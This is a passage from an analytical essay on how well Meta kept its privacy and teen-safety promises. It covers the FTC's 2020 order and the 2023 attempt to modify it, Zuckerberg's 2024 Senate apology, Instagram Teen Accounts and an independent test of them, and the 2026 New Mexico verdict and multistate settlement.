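The certifications may be the most important addition. Nobody inside Facebook can outvote Zuckerberg, but a false certification could bring him civil or even criminal penalties, which gives him a personal reason to find out whether the privacy program works. This incentive is limited, because a chief executive who is told little can honestly certify that he knows of no breach.

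The FTC said the committee would remove Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. Chopra replied that Zuckerberg could largely choose the directors who nominate its members. Zuckerberg could not remove a member early on his own, because that would take two thirds of the shareholder vote and he held nearly 60%. But the committee can't block a product, so it does not take many decisions away from him.

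Chopra complained more broadly that the order regulates paperwork. He compared it to letting carmakers write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them. This is a fair description of the product reviews. Facebook was planning to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram at the time, and the order let it do so without asking users, as long as it documented the risks and how it would handle them.

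The comparison is less fair to the rest of the order, which contains some flat rules. Facebook may not use phone numbers collected for security in its advertising. It must get express consent before it uses facial recognition in ways that go materially beyond what it has told users. It must encrypt passwords, and it may not ask new users for the passwords to their email accounts. Chopra conceded in a footnote that such rules were "meaningful", though he thought they dealt with single lapses and left the business unchanged. Their advantage is that Facebook breaks the order if, for example, it targets an advertisement with a security number, however good its paperwork is.

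### What Facebook got in return

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, doubted that the terms would have a "meaningful disciplining effect". She wanted to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg in open court, according to NewsBusters' *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019). The majority thought litigation would take too long. Chopra accepted that a trial was risky, but said the FTC had not finished investigating. By his account, Facebook had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files, and the majority cited no deposition of Zuckerberg or any other executive.

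The FTC nevertheless gave up its claims against Facebook and its officers and directors. It released Facebook from liability for every earlier breach of the 2012 order, "whether known or unknown", and for all other deceptive or unfair conduct that the FTC already knew about. Chopra said he could not find another FTC order with a release as broad. He also noted that on the same day the agency charged the former head of Cambridge Analytica, a much smaller company, by name.

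The shareholders who sued Facebook's directors complained instead that the company had paid the FTC too much. Both complaints could be right if part of the $5 billion bought protection for Zuckerberg, because the shareholders would have overpaid while the public still got too little.

Chopra gave children's privacy as an example of what the release might cover. His evidence included a complaint that child advocates filed in 2018 about Facebook's app for children. The FTC's next case centered on that app.

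### The FTC's 2023 proposal

On 3 May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order again. It made three allegations, which show quite different things about the new order.

The first was that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy program. The outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses that together posed "substantial risks to the public", according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025). A letter from campaigners, EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, quotes the assessor as finding that the program needed "substantial additional work".

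The assessment covered October 2020 to April 2021, the program's first six months under review. A large company could easily have an unfinished program at that stage. The findings were two years old when the FTC announced them, so they can't show whether Meta had closed the gaps by then, but they do show that the stronger assessor was willing to criticize the company.

The second allegation concerned Messenger Kids, a chat app for children under 13 in which parents were supposed to approve every contact. When campaigners criticized the app, Facebook answered that parents were "always in control", according to Fortune (2023). The FTC alleged that from late 2017 to mid-2019, children could sometimes talk to people their parents had not approved, in group chats and group video calls. If so, Facebook broke a simple promise that parents had little means of checking. The alleged conduct came before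 the 2020 order, so it is evidence only of how Facebook complied with the earlier order.

The third was that Facebook had not fully kept a promise it made in 2018, the year of its Cambridge Analytica apology. It had promised to cut off an app's access to a user's private information once the user had not opened the app for 90 days. According to the FTC, some developers kept this access until mid-2020.

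The proposed changes went much further than the 2020 terms. The two most important were:

- Meta could use data from people under 18 only to provide its services or for security. It could not profit from the data, even after they became adults.
- Meta could not release any new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps.

The second change would have answered one of Chopra's objections by giving the assessor something close to a veto. Both changes would have been a far greater burden on Meta than extra documentation, because they would have restricted its advertising and its freedom to launch products.

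Meta called the move a "political stunt" and promised to "vigorously fight" it. It also complained that the FTC let the Chinese-owned app TikTok "operate without constraint on American soil", according to JD Supra's *In this corner, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC)* (2023). The comparison with TikTok did not address whether the allegations were true. In a 179-page formal response filed the following April, Meta (2024) disputed the FTC's findings as inaccurate or incomplete and challenged the agency's power to change the order at all.

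### Who may change the order

The courts have spent most of their time on that second argument. In the 2020 settlement, Judge Kelly signed a court order that made Facebook pay the penalty and agree to a new FTC order, whose text was attached. Meta argues that the attachment is part of what the judge approved, so only his court can revise it. The FTC argues that the attachment became an ordinary FTC order, which the law allows the agency to reopen if conditions have changed or the public interest requires it.

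Kelly sided with the FTC in November 2023. He explained that he had ordered Facebook to accept the new terms but had not himself ordered it to obey them, so he had no jurisdiction over changes to them. Two days later Meta filed a second lawsuit, arguing that the FTC's proceeding was unconstitutional. Another judge refused to halt the proceeding, and in March 2024 an appeals court also refused, finding that none of Meta's five constitutional arguments was likely to succeed under existing precedent.

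Meta made a more practical argument at a hearing that November, recorded in the FTC's *Facebook OTSC Hearing Oral Argument* (2024). Its lawyer pointed out that Facebook had clearly agreed in 2012 that the FTC could modify the order, but that the 2020 order contained no such clause, and he inferred that the omission was deliberate. This argument has some force, because a company that pays $5 billion to settle a case will expect the terms not to change. But the FTC's power to modify orders comes from a statute, and the commissioners decided in January 2025 that they did not need Facebook's agreement.

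Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the FTC might drop its effort to modify the order once Donald Trump's appointees took over. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican commissioner about to become chair, instead agreed that the agency could modify it. His separate opinion, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), added that modifying an order is not the same as enforcing it. Only a court can compel Meta to comply or fine it for failing to. So even if the FTC wins everything it asked for in 2023, Meta will face tighter rules but no fine for the alleged breaches.

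In May 2025 a federal appeals court overturned Kelly's ruling and sent the case back to his court. It held that his court had kept jurisdiction over enforcing the settlement, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that in November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing before a federal judge in Washington that the court's authority was exclusive. Three and a half years after the FTC's proposal, the two sides were still disputing who could decide on it, and the ban on profiting from minors' data had not taken effect.

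### The two orders under the four tests

If the FTC's allegations are right, Facebook only partly delivered the reforms required by the 2012 order. It had a privacy program and an assessor, but it allegedly continued to mislead users about what friends' apps could see. Under the 2020 order, the assessor did its work and reported problems, but the FTC alleges that the privacy program itself fell short.

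The 2012 order did not stop Facebook from repeating the conduct that had led to it. Facebook risked $16,000 for each violation, but users could not see their data being shared, and the FTC announced its investigation only after the Cambridge Analytica reports of 2018. More than six years passed between the first alleged breach and the penalty. A company could reasonably have expected to get away with breaking the order. The second order carries a more credible threat because it came with a $5 billion fine and Zuckerberg must sign the compliance certifications. It is unknown whether the order has improved Meta's behavior, since the published findings barely extend past the first year.

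The 2020 order is still in force, and Meta is resisting attempts to make it stricter. The clearest advantage of a binding order over an apology is that the company can't drop its requirements at will. Meta can't abolish the assessor the way Facebook abolished its user votes.

The FTC can demand the assessor's reports and records of Facebook's privacy decisions and can question the company's staff, but the public learns only what the FTC chooses to release. The agency redacted so much of its published 2023 allegations that it is unclear what the assessor found, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three* (2023) noted. The redactions include the number of gaps the assessor identified.

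## The 2024 apology to families and the teen protections that followed

The FTC's 2023 proposal was partly about children's data. By then Meta faced a more prominent complaint, that Instagram itself was harming teenagers, and much of the evidence came from former employees.

### Warnings from inside

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published the Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee who later testified before the Senate. In one document, Instagram's researchers had written that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The same month, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13 but did not promise to abandon the idea.

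Some executives were already worried. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, who ran the company's global affairs, emailed Zuckerberg to ask for more staff to work on users' well-being. *Whistleblower says Zuckerberg grilling was just Capitol Hill talk* (Ortutay and Hadero, 2024) reported that Clegg tried again in November with a smaller proposal, and that the company does not appear to have approved anything. The released emails contain no reply from Zuckerberg, but Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a memo in which Clegg's assistant wrote that the request had "lost out to the various other pressures and priorities".

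Clegg had wanted between 45 and 84 engineers. Blumenthal put the cost at about $50 million in a quarter in which the company earned $9.2 billion. His estimate is surely too high, since it comes to almost $600,000 for each of 84 engineers over three months, but it is still only about half a percent of the quarter's earnings.

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and a consultant at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He told senators in November 2023 that he had warned Zuckerberg by email and that nothing had come of it, according to NTD's *Meta Restricting Certain Content for Teens on Facebook, Instagram*. His main evidence was an internal survey that asked Instagram users about bad experiences in the past seven days. Senator Josh Hawley later read out figures for girls aged 13 to 15. He said that within a week, 37% had seen unwanted nudity, 24% had received unwanted sexual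 advances and 17% had come across self-harm content.

### "Would you like now to apologize?"

On 31 January 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the heads of Meta, TikTok, Snap, X and Discord about the exploitation of children online. Parents in the audience held up photographs of children who had died. Rev's transcript, *Senate Hearing with CEOs of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord* (2024), records an exchange of about six minutes between Senator Hawley and Zuckerberg.

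Hawley began by disputing Zuckerberg's opening statement, which said that research had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. Zuckerberg had cited a National Academies review that found no support for such an effect "at the population level". Hawley responded with Instagram's own research on teenage girls. Both could be right, because the average can stay flat while some teenagers get much worse. Teenagers who blame Instagram for their anxiety may also be mistaken about the cause.

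Hawley then read out Béjar's figures and asked whom Zuckerberg had fired over them. Zuckerberg would not say. When Hawley asked whether he had compensated any of the victims, he replied, "I don't believe so." Hawley pointed out that the families were in the room and that Zuckerberg was on national television, and asked whether he would like to apologize to them.

Zuckerberg stood, turned to face the parents and said, "I'm sorry for everything that you have all gone through, it's terrible." He told them that no one should have to suffer what their families had suffered, and that this was why Meta invested so much and would continue its "industry-leading efforts" to spare others the same.

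Hawley asked Zuckerberg twice whether he would take personal responsibility. Zuckerberg answered that he saw his job, and the company's, as "building the best tools that we can to keep our community safe". When Hawley asked whether he would set up a compensation fund with his own money, Zuckerberg said these were complicated issues and never agreed to one.

### How it differed from the earlier apologies

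Confino (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just stood up in congress and apologized to the families*, called it "a rare public apology", but Fox 2 Detroit's *A brief history of Mark Zuckerberg's public apologies* (2024) lists five earlier ones. The setting was new, though. Zuckerberg had posted his 2006 and 2007 apologies on his own site after days or weeks of thought, whereas this time a senator asked him for one and he had a few seconds to respond.

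That may explain some of the wording, but the 2024 apology was also very different in substance from his main earlier ones, which named something the company had done. In 2006 he apologized for giving users too little control over News Feed, and in 2007 for making Beacon opt-out. In 2018 he said "It was my mistake". In 2024 he said he was sorry for what the families had gone through. He did not address whether Meta's platforms had played a role in it, as The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg apologises to child exploitation victims* (2024) pointed out.

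Zuckerberg had a legal reason to word his apology carefully. Dozens of states and hundreds of parents were already suing Meta over harm to children, and their lawyers could have quoted any admission in court. His caution was understandable, but it meant the apology conceded nothing that Meta was disputing.

The 2024 promise was also weaker than the earlier ones. In 2010 Zuckerberg had offered simpler privacy controls within weeks, and in 2018 Facebook listed steps it would take. In 2024 he promised to continue what Meta was already doing. "Industry-leading" is an odd standard for child safety, because a company can lead an industry with poor protections and still leave many children unprotected.

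Neveen Radwan attended the hearing. Her daughter had developed anorexia and nearly died after Instagram and TikTok drew her into dieting content. Radwan told Ortutay and Hadero that she appreciated the apology but it was "a little bit too little, too late".

### The measures of January 2024

Meta made its definite promises in product announcements, two of which came before the apology, on 9 and 25 January. The committee's chairman, Dick Durbin, said that several companies had "coincidentally" improved child safety in the week before the hearing. TikTok's chief executive said "We didn't do them last week" after listing his own company's protections.

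Meta's *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024) set out the first group:

- Instagram and Facebook would hide posts about self-harm, and other content unsuitable for their age, from teenagers' feeds, even when a friend had posted them. Until then Meta had only aimed not to recommend such posts.
- Meta would move all existing teenage users to its strictest content setting, which new ones already had.
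- Instagram would hide more search results about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, for adults as well, and direct people to sources of help.
- A notification would invite teenagers to switch to more private settings with a single tap.

Explaining the first change to the senators, Zuckerberg said Meta had believed that people thinking about self-harm needed to be able to express it and find support. He said experts were now moving towards the view that it was better not to show teenagers posts about self-harm at all.

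The second announcement, Meta's *Introducing Stricter Message Settings for Teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), introduced limits on messages from strangers. By default, users under 16 (under 18 in some countries) would receive Instagram messages only from people they followed or were already connected to. Parents who used Instagram's supervision tools could now approve or refuse changes to a teenager's default settings. Previously, Instagram had only notified them of changes, according to The Independent's *Under-18s now unable to get messages from strangers on Instagram and Facebook*.

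James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the message limits "about as useless as a screen door on a submarine". He argued in the group's *Statement on Meta's New Messaging Settings for Teens* (2024) that a teenager could get round them by following the adult or by changing the setting. He was right about both, at least for teenagers whose parents did not supervise the account. Eight months later Meta stopped under-16s from getting round the limits by changing the setting, but they could still do so by following the adult.

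### Teen Accounts

On 17 September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which bundle these and other restrictions and turn them on automatically. The announcement came just before a House committee considered the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms responsible for harmful design. Meta had lobbied against the bill. The table combines Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) with two later announcements by Instagram.

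| Protection | Announced | On by default for | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private account | September 2024 | All under-16s; new users aged 16 and 17 | A parent for under-16s, otherwise the teenager |
| Messages only from people the teenager follows or is connected to | September 2024 | All teenagers | The same |
| Strictest filters for sensitive content and offensive words | September 2024 | All teenagers | The same |
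| Reminder to leave after 60 minutes; notifications muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | September 2024 | All teenagers | The same |
| No live broadcasts; blurring of suspected nudity in messages | April 2025 | Under-16s | A parent |
| "13+" content, modeled on film ratings | October 2025 | All under-18s | A parent |

A teenager who needs permission must first set up supervision with a parent. Parents of 16- and 17-year-olds can also turn on supervision, and those teenagers then need permission too. Supervising parents can see whom their teenager has messaged in the past week but can't read the messages. They can also set a daily time limit that locks the app, or block it at certain hours.

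The "13+" setting was the largest later change, because it took the choice away from older teenagers as well. Instagram said the body that rates American films had neither helped design the setting nor endorsed it. Parents can choose a stricter version called Limited Content, which blocks more posts and stops the teenager from seeing, writing or receiving comments. Ortutay reported in *Instagram says it will limit teens to PG-13 content by default* that the update also covered teenagers' chats with AI. Meta began with the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and expanded the setting to other countries in April 2026, according to its *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026).

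Teen Accounts are much better designed than most of the company's earlier reforms because they apply to everyone Instagram knows to be a teenager, whereas Clear History helped only the few people who found it. In April 2025 Instagram reported that at least 54 million teenagers had Teen Accounts and that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, since users that age need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions. It shows that the defaults stayed on, which matters, but it doesn't measure whether they protected anyone.

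These protections depend on Instagram knowing a user's age. A child who joins at ten by claiming to be 13 will count as an adult at 15. When Meta launched Teen Accounts, it required teenagers to verify their age if they tried to use an account with an adult birthday. It dropped this check in March 2025, saying that it "didn't work as well as we'd hoped" and had locked out some parents who shared a device with their children. Meta replaced it with software that looks for teenagers who have given an adult birthday and applies the same restrictions to them. The software may work better than the check. Meta was candid about the failure, but it disclosed it in an update to its original, six-month-old announcement, which few parents are likely to have reread.

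### The test of 47 tools

Béjar next tested the tools himself, first in March 2025 and again in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They published the results that September with the campaign groups Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS, as Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). Two parents whose children had died wrote the foreword.

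The method was borrowed from computer security, where testers attack a system to find its weak points:

1. The testers started from Meta's own list of 53 safety announcements for Instagram. They left out two because testing them would have meant uploading harmful content, and four because they were not mainly about safety. That left 47.
2. They created accounts posing as teenagers, supervising parents and strangers, and left the default settings on.
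3. For each tool they acted out situations in which it should step in. Sometimes they behaved like an ordinary user, sometimes like a teenager dodging a restriction and sometimes like an adult trying to reach one. They recorded the screen.
4. They rated a tool red if it had gone or if anyone could get round it in under three minutes, yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked well.

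| Type of tool | Tested | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Time spent | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 47 | 8 (17%) | 9 (19%) | 30 (64%) |

Nine of the 30 red tools never appeared during testing, and the testers concluded that Meta had apparently discontinued them. They found another 20 easy to get around, which leaves one unexplained.

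Six of the 47 were measures from January 2024, so the results also show how those had fared after more than a year.

| Promised in January 2024 | What the testers found in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hide self-harm and other unsuitable content from teenagers | Test accounts still saw posts promoting self-harm and eating disorders |
| Hide search results about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Only very specific searches were blocked, and a typing error was enough to get past |
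| Offer more private settings in a single tap | No longer available |
| Remind teenagers to close the app after ten minutes on a feature such as Reels late at night | The reminder never appeared |
| Stop strangers from messaging under-16s | In March an adult could start a chat by replying to a teenager's Story; Meta had fixed this by April |
| Let parents approve or refuse changes to settings | Worked |

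The message gap is the most serious of these failures. Meta first announced in 2021 that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them, and Zuckerberg repeated the claim for under-16s under oath at the 2024 hearing. No evidence shows whether the gap already existed when he testified. Meta fixed it quickly, but conversations started through it stayed open, and the test accounts received no warning about them. Instagram also kept recommending that teenagers follow adults they did not know, and any adult a teenager followed could message them. Steyer had pointed out this weakness on the day of the announcement.

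The missing one-tap prompt matters much less because Teen Accounts now turn on most of the same settings automatically, which protects teens better than an opt-in prompt.

Simple rules about who may do what generally worked better than filters that had to recognize harmful material. Teenagers needed approval to make an account public, and the overnight muting worked. But Hidden Words, which is supposed to filter out abuse, did not stop one test account from telling another to kill herself. When a tester misspelled a search about self-harm, Meta's AI correctly interpreted the search, but the results still listed accounts that promoted self-harm. Supervising parents saw none of this because their screen showed only the topics the teenager had picked from a list.

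### What the percentages can and can't show

The headline figure of 17% understates how many tools did what Meta claimed. To earn a green rating, a tool also had to be on by default, prevent harm rather than reduce it, and make Instagram safer for other users. In their notes, the testers describe at least 11 of the 47 tools as working, including the options to block someone and to turn off comments. By that count, the share rises to about 23%, which is still poor.

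The percentages also depend on how Meta divided its announcements. The 47 items include a filter from 2016 and several updates to the same search protection, so a single weak tool can count more than once. The eight failures on sensitive content are better evidence of one large problem than of eight separate ones.

Fairplay did not measure how often teenagers come to harm. Test accounts can prove that an adult was able to message a child, but not how many adults did. The people behind the tests were not neutral. Béjar is a prominent critic of Meta, and the campaign groups want Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, though the university researchers took no position on it. This is a reason to check what they judged to be a serious flaw, but a weaker reason to doubt the recordings. The tests also ended before the "13+" setting arrived, so they can't show whether it works.

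### Meta's reply

Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Meta defends its child safety efforts* that Meta called the findings "misleading" and "dangerously speculative". According to the San Antonio Observer, Meta said that Teen Accounts led the industry and that its features reduced unwanted contact and exposure to harmful content. These claims could be true even if most of the test results are right, because a filter that misses a lot of harmful posts may still remove many others, though only Meta has the data to show how many.

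When an earlier Wall Street Journal test found Instagram recommending sexual videos to teenage accounts, Meta called the test an artificial experiment that did not match how teenagers really use the app. That objection partly applies to the 2025 test too, because the testers deliberately searched for self-harm content before Instagram recommended more of it. But their new accounts had received other sensitive content before they searched for anything, and a teenager in distress might well make the same searches.

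No independent study has shown that Teen Accounts make teenagers safer. Meta cites a survey it paid for, in which 94% of parents called the accounts helpful, but the survey measured opinions rather than results. The best outside evidence in Meta's favor comes from its critics, who found that parental approval worked, praised a tool that lets users quietly restrict a bully, and confirmed that Meta had closed the message gap.

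Other companies don't seem to do much better. An article carried by the Social Science Research Council describes a follow-up test of four platforms, including TikTok and Snapchat, in which 51 of 86 child-safety features (about 60%) were broken, missing or too hard to find. That is close to Instagram's share of red ratings. On Snapchat, adults could find and message teenagers without any restriction. These results support Meta's claim to be no worse than its rivals, but they also show that protections can be "industry-leading" and still be weak.

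Meta can also point to its spending. Zuckerberg told the senators that the company had spent around $5 billion on safety and security in the previous year and had about 40,000 people working on it. Senator Chris Coons compared the spending with Meta's annual revenue of about $116 billion, of which it was roughly 4%. The $5 billion covers far more than teen safety, so it is little help in judging how Meta handled Clegg's request for 84 engineers.

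### The teen protections under the four tests

| | Delivered? | Worked? | Lasted? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding harmful content and searches (January 2024) | Partly | Poorly in 2025 | Meta tightened the content rules in October 2025 | Whether it can fail, but not how often |
| Limits on messages (January 2024) | Yes | Only after a repair in 2025, and not against adults whom teenagers follow | Yes | The same |
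| Late-night reminders (January 2024) | Unknown | Not in any test | Unknown | Yes, with a test account |
| Automatic restrictions and parental approval (September 2024) | Yes, in every country by June 2025 | The approvals did, many of the filters did not | Yes, and Meta has added to them | Partly |
| Age check for adult birthdays (September 2024) | Yes | No, by Meta's own account | Dropped within about six months | Meta disclosed it |

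Meta kept to its timetable for Teen Accounts and had already made them stricter before the 2026 settlement with the states added further limits. It has been less reliable with smaller tools. The testers could not find Take a Break, a reminder Meta had promoted heavily in 2021, in the settings, though Meta still listed it among its safety tools. Instagram also replaced an option to hide the number of views on a post with an option to hide shares, without announcing the change.

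Outsiders can check these protections far better than Beacon's promise to delete data, because anyone can open a test account. But they can't find out how often the protections fail. Coons asked Zuckerberg whether Meta reports how many times people view posts that break its rules on suicide and self-harm. Zuckerberg said it doesn't, and that it focuses on "prevalence", which normally means the share of all views that go to such posts.

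He told another senator that Meta's systems automatically find about 99% of the content it removes. That figure does not measure prevalence. If Instagram removes 100 posts and its software found 99 of them, the figure is 99% whether Instagram missed ten other posts or ten thousand.

Even a perfect count of rule-breaking posts would miss a lot of what hurts teenagers. According to Fairplay, more than 90% of the content that users reported for bullying broke no rule. Surveys can capture this harm because teenagers describe what happened to them. Fairplay wants Meta to publish such results regularly, and Meta could reuse the questions from the Instagram survey that Béjar sent to Zuckerberg.

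## The 2026 trials and the settlement with the states

Outsiders with test accounts can't find out how often Instagram's protections fail, but lawsuits can force Meta to disclose its records. Two large cases that American states brought against Meta over children's safety reached trial in 2026. A jury in New Mexico found against Meta. Most of the other states settled with it in August, eight days after a federal trial began.

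### The verdict in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had made Facebook and Instagram a "breeding ground" for child predators. Meta denied the allegation. *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million* (Maruf, 2026) describes a trial in two phases.

The first trial was about whether Meta had misled users about dangers on its platforms. In March the jury found the company liable on all counts, including willfully "unfair and deceptive" trade practices, and Meta was ordered to pay $375 million. Facebook had settled the Beacon lawsuit and both FTC cases before any court ruled on the allegations, but this case reached a verdict. The jury was not asked whether Meta had kept any particular promise.

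In the second phase the judge chose the remedies. On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for children's mental health, in a ruling that compared the company to polluting factories. Meta must also make several changes in the state:

- delete the accounts and personal information of children under 13
- turn off push notifications for under-18s during school hours and overnight
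- make teenagers' accounts private automatically
- stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualized exchanges with users

The judge refused to order changes to the design of Meta's algorithms. Such an order would probably have violated the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In a settlement, however, a company can agree to changes that a court could not impose.

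Meta said it would appeal. It also said that it had been open about how hard it is to find "bad actors" and that it remained confident in its record on protecting teenagers. The two sums total $942 million.

### Eight days in Oakland

The federal case also began in 2023, when 29 states sued Meta after an investigation prompted by the Facebook Files and other press reports. The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). They also said it had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, which federal law forbids. This second claim concerned Meta relying on the ages users gave (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). Meta called the states' claims "unsubstantiated" and pointed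 to the protections it had built.

Four of the states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went first in a bellwether trial, a test case that helps both sides judge what the remaining claims are worth. It opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August, and the court expected it to run through October. A former Meta engineer testified that the company had taken a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified on 25 August and denied hiding information about the app's safety.

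The jury was also due to hear from Zuckerberg, but the two sides settled the next day. The shareholders' trial in Delaware had ended the same way a year earlier, before he could testify.

James Steyer of Common Sense Media thought Zuckerberg had seen "the hammer coming down", because damaging evidence was emerging in court while California considered new legislation. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) quoted him in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* as saying that the deal proved "the prospect of paying real money works". That is plausible, but the states had reasons to settle too. They could have lost, and even a victory might have led to years of appeals, which New Mexico may still face.

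### Who settled

News reports gave different numbers of states. The figure of 29 refers to the plaintiffs in the federal lawsuit. Nine other attorneys general had sued Meta separately in their own states, and the settlement also included states that had not been part of the federal case. A statement by the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, 51 parties in all.

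Other accounts say 52, and ABC News used both numbers in the same article. The higher number most likely includes Texas, which made a separate agreement with Meta that month, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

New Mexico and Florida remained outside the settlement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*).

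### How much Meta will pay

The amounts differ for the same reason. New Jersey's attorney general, who helped lead the negotiations, announced between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Meta's announcement, *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), gives about $18 billion. AEI, a think tank, uses that figure for the multistate and Texas agreements together.

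| | Multistate settlement | Meta's figures, which appear to include Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | $12.1 billion | About $12.7 billion |
| Dependent on rivals | About $5 billion | About $5.3 billion |
| Maximum | $17.1 billion | About $18 billion |

If the difference is all due to Texas, that state could receive up to about $0.9 billion.

Meta will pay in annual installments over ten years. The guaranteed $12.1 billion averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta expected to record an expense of about $10 billion, less than the guaranteed total, probably because payments due years from now are worth less in today's dollars.

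This sum is much larger than the $5 billion Facebook paid the FTC in 2019, but smaller relative to the company's size. The FTC penalty equaled about 9% of a year's revenue, while the guaranteed part of the 2026 settlement equals 6%, and Meta has a decade to pay it. Hong (2026) calculates in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* that even the full $17.1 billion was only 1.17% of Meta's market value.

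Comparing individual states makes Uthmeier's complaint look more reasonable. Virginia's share is $353 million and Alabama's is about $117 million. New Mexico has roughly a quarter of Virginia's population, and its court ordered Meta to pay $942 million. But New Mexico could still lose that money on appeal, while most of Virginia's share is guaranteed.

### The part that depends on rivals

The remaining $5 billion or so depends on what Meta's competitors do. By Meta's account, YouTube and TikTok must each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and make a matching payment. Half of the conditional money depends on YouTube and half on TikTok. Bansal and Hendrix, citing the settlement itself, add Snap and say the rivals must be bound to "substantively equivalent obligations".

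If that happens, Meta must also lengthen its own night block and tighten its daily limit. Meta argues that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another, and it published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same rules.

The argument has some merit, since strict limits on Instagram would achieve little if teenagers spent the same hours on TikTok. It also suits Meta, which would lose less of teenagers' attention to competitors. But TikTok and YouTube have little reason to agree voluntarily to a large payment. The states now have an extra reason to pursue them, because a similar settlement with either company could also bring in more money from Meta. I would treat $12.1 billion as the size of the settlement until that happens.

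### What changes for teenagers

The new rules apply to under-18s on Facebook and Instagram in the participating states and territories. Most must stay in place for ten years.

| Change | What it does | On automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Allows two hours a day on the two apps combined | Yes, and only a parent can lift it |
| Night block | Stops posting and viewing of feeds, Stories and Reels from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes |
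| School hours | Mutes most notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Yes |
| Prompts | Appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes in a day | Yes |
| Like counts | Hides the number of likes and reactions on everyone's posts | Yes |
| Feed without personal recommendations | Replaces the feed chosen by Meta's algorithms | No, but a parent can require it |
| Autoplay control | Stops videos from starting by themselves | No, but a parent can require it |

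Direct messages are exempt from the daily limit, the night block and the muting. Meta already blocked cosmetic-surgery filters for teenagers and will now block extreme makeup filters too. Parents who supervise an account will learn when their teenager links a second account or tries to change a protective setting.

The daily limit is the clearest improvement on Teen Accounts, which only reminded teenagers to leave after an hour. It applies to Instagram and Facebook combined, so a teenager who has spent 90 minutes on Instagram will have 30 minutes left on Facebook. Teenagers can turn the limit off if a parent agrees, although some reports called it a hard cap and Meta's summary says teenagers "can't turn off" the limit. A second account counts toward the total only if Meta detects that it belongs to the same person.

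These rules have a good chance of working as described. Simple rules generally did better than filters in the 2025 tests, and time limits and hidden counts are very simple. Anyone with a test account can check whether the rules work. They may not make teenagers healthier, though, because a teenager can still see plenty of distressing posts in two hours.

The settlement looks weaker on the posts themselves. Meta says it will "maintain" its existing 13+ content standards and keep trying to improve its systems. Instagram's content filters did badly in the 2025 tests, but those tests came before the 13+ setting, so it isn't yet clear whether the current standards are good enough.

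The personalized feed, which is central to how the apps hold people's attention, stays on by default. Meta has agreed to remind teenagers periodically that they have a choice, which should help. But few people have used optional controls such as Off-Facebook Activity, and I expect many teenagers to keep the default feed.

### Checking ages

These protections don't apply to a teenager whom Meta mistakes for an adult. Within a year, Meta must have a system that separates children under 13, teenagers and adults, and the system must meet set accuracy thresholds. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that this would test how well such systems perform and how companies handle people they misclassify. A system that treats every doubtful case as a teenager will correctly identify more teenagers but also put more adults under a two-hour limit.

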